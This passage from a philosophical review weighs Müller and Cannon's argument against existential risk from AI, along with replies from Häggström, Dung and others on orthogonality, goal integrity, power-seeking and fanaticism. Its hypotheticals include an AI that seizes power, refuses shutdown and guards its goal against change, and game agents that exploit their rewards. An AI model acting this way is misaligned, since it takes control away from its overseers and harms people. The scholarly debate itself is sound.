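The distinction isn't entirely arbitrary. Everything on the left is a claim about what would help the system win, which a system built to win has reason to work out. Knowing that "Some things are more important than my winning" doesn't help it predict anything about Go. The system could understand that sentence, and know that nearly everyone agrees with it, but have no use for it except in predicting what people will do. To imagine this from the inside, a LessWrong commenter suggested supposing that you are in a simulation full of unconscious characters, and that everyone real, including your children, will be tortured forever unless white wins one game of Go. You would bribe, seize power and refuse to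 be switched off, and talk of honourable play wouldn't sway you.

Another commenter offered a version of AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings while pursuing a fixed reward. The reply was that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all, and Müller and Cannon say in the paper that it has no room for revising them. But this rather supports the commenter, because AIXI isn't confined to one game and shows that a wide view of the world and a fixed goal can coexist, at least in theory, even though AIXI needs far too much computation for anyone to build it. Müller and Cannon themselves allow that there may be a continuum of notions of intelligence, with room for a technical "middle way", which they leave unexplored.

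### Two repairs and a cautious conclusion

Relativism about goals could rescue the argument. If no goal is better than any other, a superintelligence has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals, and orthogonality holds even for general intelligence. Müller and Cannon object that people who warn of existential risk neither state this assumption nor defend it. They add that it would force these people to admit that extinction is a "risk" only by their own ethics and may be a good outcome by someone else's, with no way to discuss who is right. The claim that there would be no way to discuss it is too hasty. Olle Häggström, the Chalmers mathematician, doubts that there are objective moral truths but argues about ethics almost daily, and he called the claim a "pretty bad straw man".

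The second repair is that the machine might know what is right without being moved to do it. Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, while Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and better motivation. Müller and Cannon accept that this repair is possible but ask whether there can be moral insight without moral motivation, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. The last two questions shift from moral motivation to motivation in general, which a paperclip maximiser has even though it lacks moral motivation. Müller and Cannon also say that the repaired argument no longer needs orthogonality, whereas many defenders would say that the repair is simply orthogonality, properly understood.

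Müller and Cannon conclude that there is "as yet" no sound argument for existential risk from AI. They add that highly capable instrumental AI, though not a superintelligence, could do very significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly. They also admit that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument, so they consider the risk still worth investigating when so much is at stake. On LessWrong, Müller said that they would like to see a sound argument and had tried without success to strengthen the standard one.

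### Would reflection change the goal?

The central dispute is about what an agent would do after reflecting on its goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and would sometimes do so, but thinks it would rarely change them. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and the standard it has at that moment is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be to keep its present goal.

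This is why lists of the means covered by instrumental convergence usually include "goal integrity", keeping one's final goal intact, alongside survival and resources. As an exception, Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal for the sake of paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes further cases in which an agent's circumstances, rather than the worth of the new goal, give it reason to rewrite its goal.

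Häggström replies to the AlphaGo+++ list that "accessible" has two meanings. The system can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but that doesn't mean it will conclude that it does. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If utility means Go wins, the claim about killing all humans is also false, because killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero when the number of wins stays the same. Müller explained on LessWrong that he and Cannon had meant utility in Bentham's sense, as pleasure over pain. Häggström's paper also covers that reading, arguing that the system could agree that killing everyone would leave less pleasure in the world without caring about it.

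Häggström himself points out the weak spot in this reply. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. He concedes that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that sort, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

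Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because by the time the failure occurs it no longer has that goal. A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. If she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall blue at that moment and is giving up a means she needs. The critic seems right, at least if wanting the wall blue means wanting it to end up blue, whatever she wants tomorrow.

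Another commenter explained the difference by what an agent adds up. V<sub>0</sub> stands for its values now, V<sub>*t*</sub> for its values at a later time *t*, and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> for the state of the world then. An agent that maximises Σ V<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) judges the whole future by its present values, so it has reason to protect them. An agent that maximises Σ V<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it would readily switch to values that are very easy to satisfy. Which kind a machine will be depends on how people build and train it, not on its intelligence alone. Häggström's mechanism is therefore a strong reason to expect stable goals in the first kind of agent, but it doesn't prove that every superintelligence will have them. The second kind doesn't help Müller and Cannon's case either, because its goals drift towards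 what is easy to satisfy rather than towards what is good.

### What each side must assume about morality

For reflection to make a superintelligence safe, moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must motivate it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He grants that his argument fails if all three conditions hold, but doubts that they do. Even if they do, people would be safe only if the true morality required keeping them alive. Bostrom has pointed out that if the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence that followed it would have reason to replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse the idea.

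On LessWrong, Müller said that he and his co-author had tried not to assume moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. That is reasonable if the aim is only to find a gap in someone else's argument, but they also claim that if both premises use the same notion of intelligence, at least one of them is false. If that notion is general intelligence, their claim requires that high levels of intelligence rule out some goals, and the mere ability to reflect doesn't rule out any. Müller came close to acknowledging this when he asked, in the same discussion, whether a machine's reflection would resemble human reflection on morality. He also said that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that an agent might need some fixed goal to judge anything at all.

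Leonard Dung wrote a fuller defence of orthogonality, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), while working at PAIR, Müller's own centre in Erlangen. He argues that objections like Müller and Cannon's misread the thesis, which is only that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might therefore write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to act on them.

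Dung also addresses moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Together these views seem to guarantee that a superintelligence would behave well, since it would know the moral truth and be motivated to act on it. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

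Dung's positive case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward its designers specify. Developers can train systems to excel at collecting very different rewards, including silly ones, and some game-playing systems have learned to circle around collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung treats the reward as roughly the system's final goal. This is a substantial assumption, because a system trained on a reward may end up with a different goal. He also leaves open whether every reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

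So defenders of the risk argument must also assume that at least some highly intelligent machines could believe an act is wrong, or say so convincingly, without being motivated to avoid it. They must also assume that such machines will have fairly stable goals, and by 2016 Müller already doubted whether anything without feelings could have goals. Still, these assumptions are only about what some machines might be like, whereas showing that every superintelligence would be safe would require a claim about all of them.

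### Does the argument need orthogonality this strong?

The paper's premise that a superintelligence could have any goal is stronger than the argument requires. The argument needs only the claim that great ability doesn't guarantee harmless goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses roughly this weaker version, on which training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't ensure that it will care about human welfare. Premise 1 can be weaker too. A LessWrong commenter noted that most people who worry about AI think it *could* escape human control, not that it definitely would, and Müller agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim. The machine also doesn't have to surpass people at everything. Dung thinks an AI might overpower humanity if it were superior only in some strategically important areas.

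With these changes, the argument is that people may build AI capable of escaping their control, that its abilities won't guarantee harmless goals, and that it might therefore destroy them. "Intelligence" can mean general intelligence throughout, which removes the change of meaning that Müller and Cannon complain about. But the conclusion is weaker, because, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns, showing that unfriendly AI is possible does not show that it is likely. Häggström's closing argument has the same limit. He reasons that the risk is above zero because nobody can be certain of the Tall Order. That is true, but a one-in-a-billion risk is also above zero. His own estimate, about 10% over the next hundred years, is based on other work.

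Intelligence and good behaviour might also go together in practice, even if nothing guarantees it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), cite growing evidence that more capable AI models tend to be better aligned with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Their nine studies, with 3,895 participants, found that people infer moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. This is a reason not to trust Müller and Cannon's first line of attack just because it feels natural.

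*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is closer to Müller and Cannon. It calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they completely separate intelligence from values, whereas in evolved creatures the two developed together and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may well be true of organisms, but it is less clear that it applies to machines with a different history. Even if every intelligence comes with values, those values might not protect people.

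Sceptics may do better to question the step from a bad goal to a dangerous plan. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would seek power on a catastrophic scale. Müller and Cannon raised a related question, how a Go program would ever come to think about the world outside its game, but they used it to argue that a system that could do so would also question its goals. The objection is stronger without that further claim, because a machine with a bad goal would be much less dangerous if it never sought power, whether or not it ever changed that goal.

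## What place does AGI risk have in Müller's AI ethics?

AGI risk is one of about ten problems in Müller's general account of AI ethics. He thinks philosophers should study it, but he does not organise the field around it. The main evidence is his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, first published on 30 April 2020. He has since revised it, and the new text describes the state of AI in "early 2026".

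Encyclopedia entries mostly report what other people think, so it is hard to infer the writer's own opinions from them. In the revised *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Müller summarizes his own argument with Cannon in half a sentence, in the third person, and uses the other half to say that Dung and others support orthogonality. A reader who skipped the names would not learn that Müller himself considers the argument for existential risk unsound. The summary is also imprecise, because Müller describes a clash between orthogonality and instrumental convergence, whereas the clash in the paper is between orthogonality and the singularity claim. Elsewhere in the entry he does give his own views, often after "it seems" or "it appears".

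### The 2020 and 2026 versions

Here is how the section on superintelligence changed.

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Singularity | Superintelligence & Existential Risk |
| Place | 2.10, the last debate | 2.8, before society and policy |
| Possible dates for a singularity | 30, 300 or 3,000 years away | 3, 30 or 3,000 years away |
| Is the singularity a "myth"? | The interesting philosophical question | A view from some earlier contributions |
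| If the risk is very unlikely | Discussion still justified | Discussion still justified |

The move from tenth place to eighth means little, because it results from two changes Müller made in the revision. He merged the two sections on machine ethics and moral agents, and moved employment into a new section on society, politics and economics. The 2020 version began with AI systems as tools, went on to machines as moral subjects, and finished with a possible future superintelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020), a shorter handbook chapter based on that version, already put the singularity before machine ethics. The new title is more informative than the new position, since Müller had called the word "singularity" pretty much discredited in 2014.

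In 2020 Müller was openly doubtful about superintelligence and the singularity. He wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom seemed to treat intelligence as a single scale on which any two agents can be ranked, though neither discussed intelligence at any length in his books. He thought the assumptions behind the story of superintelligence "have not been investigated in detail". He also asked whether the singularity was just a myth unrelated to the direction of actual AI research. People who work in AI often assume it is, and he suggested three possible explanations: they fear bad publicity, they overestimate the practical problems, or they have good reasons. Only the third would count against the singularity, and Müller cited a forthcoming work of his own for it, but he did not say which explanation he accepted.

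Müller drops the complaint about unexamined assumptions from the 2026 version. He now writes that the debate has moved to the mainstream and that avoiding existential risk from AGI has become a common theme in the major AI companies. He mentions the "myth" only to say that some earlier contributions tried to stop the discussion. He also cites Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argue that people who dismiss the danger are telling "survival stories" just as speculative as the stories of destruction. But he also reports that some of the discussion of long-term risk is moving away from superintelligence and extinction towards the risks of AI in general.

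In a new passage, Müller gives his own view that people face a change as fundamental as the industrial revolution if AI keeps progressing as it was in early 2026. This claim is about AI as a whole, and it could be true even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. He still considers it an open question whether AI is on course for general intelligence. He says the answer matters to ethics partly because the arguments for existential risk become more urgent as AGI gets closer.

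In both versions he does agree with Kurzweil that people underestimate exponential growth. He asks how far thirty steps would take you if the first were a metre long and each were twice as long as the last. His answer is the Moon, but you would pass the Moon on the 29th step and end up nearly three times as far away.

His reason for having the debate has not changed either. In 2020 he wrote that anyone who finds the case against a singularity compelling may still be wrong, because philosophy is not on what Kant called the secure path of a science. In 2026 he says that philosophers who, like him, think they have compelling reasons to reject the arguments for existential risk should acknowledge that they may be wrong too. He concludes that the discussion can be worthwhile even if the probability is very low. The same view was behind his 2014 plane analogy, though there he used a figure of 3%.

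### Why AI ethics is not only about risk

Some researchers discuss AI ethics mainly as a matter of finding out what might go wrong and preventing it. In the introduction to the 2026 version, Müller gives five reasons against framing the whole subject this way:

- Some ethical considerations are not about consequences.
- Where consequences do matter, people still have to work out how good or bad they are.
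- Technical discussions about avoiding risks are not part of ethics.
- Some of the bad consequences are already happening, so they are not risks.
- AI ethics should also offer a positive vision of "a future worth wanting".

The point about present harm is hard to dispute. When a biased system refuses someone a loan, that person has suffered a harm, not a risk. The point about consequences is less decisive, because people can stretch "risk" to cover rights. Müller himself notes, in his section on policy, that the EU's AI Act deals with "risks to rights" as well as risks in the ordinary sense.

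Müller distinguishes technical AI safety from AI ethics without ranking one above the other. He calls technical AI safety a "societally highly important task" that is closely related to AI ethics but not identical to it. The distinction follows from his test for an ethical problem, which is that people do not already know the right thing to do. Murder is not an ethical problem in this sense, since everyone knows it is wrong. Preventing human extinction mostly isn't one either, because nearly everyone agrees on the aim and the difficulty is how to achieve it. Müller lists the questions that remain for ethics: what values are, which of them a machine should have, and how anyone could recognise human values. One could add the question of how much people should give up now to make a disaster less likely.

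So superintelligence may have only one section out of ten partly because engineers have most of the work to do, rather than because Müller thinks the danger is small. None of his five reasons is about how likely extinction is, so even someone who thinks it likely could accept them all.

Müller also suggests that what people consider important depends on where they come from, and that superintelligence seems more central to people in affluent and peaceful societies. This may explain who worries about it, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. He says elsewhere in the entry that most AI development also takes place in affluent societies.

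### Fanaticism and the costs of caution

Müller writes that discussion of existential risk often goes together with a version of "fanaticism", a technical term in decision theory. In his 2026 version, it means the view that a very large long-run benefit, even at a low probability, overrules a medium-sized benefit that people can securely foresee.

As an invented example, suppose a vaccination programme will certainly save a million lives. A safety project costs the same and has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an extinction that would rule out 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Its expected value is 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup>, or ten million lives, ten times that of the vaccination programme. A fanatic therefore funds the safety project, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If someone objects that the probability is a thousand times lower, the fanatic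 can reply that the future might contain ten thousand times as many people.

Müller cites recent work on whether fanaticism is acceptable and adds his own point that being too cautious has a downside, as does taking too much risk. His discussion of driverless cars in the 2020 version illustrates the downside of caution. Human drivers kill about a million people a year, and autonomous vehicles promise to reduce that number, so every year of unnecessary delay would mean more deaths. Still, too much risk is the worse error, because a society that has been too cautious can change course later, though too late for the people who died in the meantime, while extinction leaves nobody to do so. One can therefore give extra weight to caution without being a fanatic.

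The charge of fanaticism also doesn't apply to many of the people who worry about AI, because it fits only someone who admits that the probability is tiny and still wants the risk to come before everything else. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. A 5% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort by ordinary standards, just as a 5% chance of a crash would keep most people off a plane.

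Müller can defend debating AGI risk even at very low probabilities without being a fanatic himself, because discussing a risk takes few resources away from more certain benefits. He would need a different argument if the debate began to take up most of the money and talent in AI ethics.

### Short-term or long-term?

That question about money and talent has divided the field for years. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and Danaher warn that the dispute could leave both short-term and long-term risks unmanaged, and they recommend keeping the assessment of particular risks separate from the politics of risk. In 2020 Müller had only reported the views of critics who wanted an ethics for the "small" problems of actual AI and saw less need for the "big ethics" of existential risk.

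Müller gave his own answer in *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics* (Müller 2025), a chapter in a book with a 2026 copyright date. The bibliography of the revised encyclopedia entry mistakenly makes Bostrom a co-author. The text of the entry cites Müller alone, and both his university's publication record and the book's table of contents list him as the only author.

Müller argues in his abstract that the choice between short-term and long-term ethics is a false dilemma. Any rational agent considers both kinds of consequence, along with other factors. People would have to favour one only in a very unusual situation, which he calls an "ethical singularity". He thinks the only serious argument that we are in such a situation assumes that the long term involves an ethically "significantly different" situation and that this difference demands ethical fanaticism. He finds little in favour of either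 assumption. He therefore concludes that people should return to the "normal balance" of expected utility and work on the problems of all relevant periods at once.

The difficulty with this is that fanaticism comes out of expected utility. If there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, then for any certain benefit *b* and any probability *p* above zero, some value *V* is large enough that

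*p* × *V* > *b*

and an agent who maximises expected utility must take the gamble. Returning to expected utility won't get rid of fanaticism unless Müller adds something to it. He could set a ceiling on value, or a threshold below which people may ignore a probability. He could also argue that extinction is not so enormously worse than other disasters, and his denial that the long term is significantly different points this way. But that is the harder premise to reject, since extinction would put an end to nearly everything else that people value.

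Rejecting fanaticism also leaves open how to divide the work between short-term and long-term problems. Two people can agree to consider both while one wants to spend 5% of the budget on superintelligence and the other 95%. If the chance of extinction this century is 10%, ordinary expected utility may well favour the larger share. If it is one in a billion, a ceiling on value could reduce the sensible share to almost nothing. So the dilemma may be false, as Müller says, but people who disagree about the probabilities can still disagree about priorities. The labels "short-term" and "long-term" are also becoming less useful, since superintelligence might arrive in three years, the shortest period Müller mentions in 2026.

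*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli 2026) belongs to a series that presents pairs of opposing views. Müller's chapter follows one by Häggström, under the heading "AI Ethics vs. AI Safety: Friends or Foes?" In their introduction, the editors describe Häggström as much more worried about existential risk than Müller, but they report that the two broadly agree on the question in the heading, because both think that people can concern themselves with near-term risks without neglecting long-term ones.

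### Is current AI heading for a singularity?

In the revised entry, Müller cites three works on this question, including his own *Philosophy of AI* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on the law, ethics and policy of AI. The chapter does not discuss a singularity by name. The closest passage is about machine learning, which had improved dramatically since about 2015. Müller thinks its limits are less restrictive than people believed for many years, because more data can suddenly make a system much better. His "honest answer" about what this means for the future of AI is "We do not know yet." He consulted some of his online sources in June 2023, so he may have written that answer well before the chapter appeared.

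He also suggests that the weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor causal reasoning, may be quite close to those of human rational choice. If so, they are weak evidence that machines will stay below human level, since people are intelligent despite similar weaknesses.

Müller is more sceptical in a later passage, where he returns to the distinction from his paper with Cannon. He says that AI has only instrumental intelligence, not the general kind that can reflect on its goals. He leaves open whether anything that is not alive can have "real goals", ones that have value for the system itself and that it recognises as important after reflection.

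The distinction suggests that making AI better at given tasks might never produce a superintelligence in Müller's sense. This offers little reassurance, because he and Cannon had already granted that purely instrumental AI could do catastrophic damage. Language models also write fluently about which goals are worth having, so whether AI still lacks the ability to reflect on goals depends on what counts as reflection. Müller gives no test for it in the chapter.

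### Robot rights and autonomous weapons

Müller also considers goals and feelings in his work on the moral status of robots. In the 2026 version, citing his 2021 article on robot rights, he says that a moral agent in the full sense needs knowledge of the world, control over its actions, the ability to act on reasons, and the capacity to feel joy or suffering. He also sees a trend towards the view that only sentient beings have moral status. In 2020 he had pointed out that people who created a conscious machine would presumably have a duty not to harm it or end its existence by switching it off. An off switch is also one of the most obvious safety measures, so if an AGI were sentient, this duty could conflict with keeping people safe.

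His work on autonomous weapons is about risk, but of a more familiar kind. Critics say these weapons create a "responsibility gap", because when one kills the wrong person, perhaps neither a human nor the machine is responsible. In the 2020 version Müller replies that we do not assume somebody is responsible for every event. He suggests that the real issue may be how the risk is distributed, citing a 2016 article on just war that he wrote with Thomas Simpson. He takes three questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's work on risk: who is exposed, who might benefit, and who decides. He also thinks autonomous weapons might make wars less bad if they reduced war crimes, as he had argued in his 2016 essay "Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News".

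Hansson's three questions would apply well to AGI. Everyone would be exposed to the risk of extinction, while a few companies make most of the decisions and hope for much of the profit. In 2020 Müller noted that writers on existential risk usually failed to connect it with the general ethics of risk. He left that remark out in 2026, and he did not apply the three questions to AGI himself.
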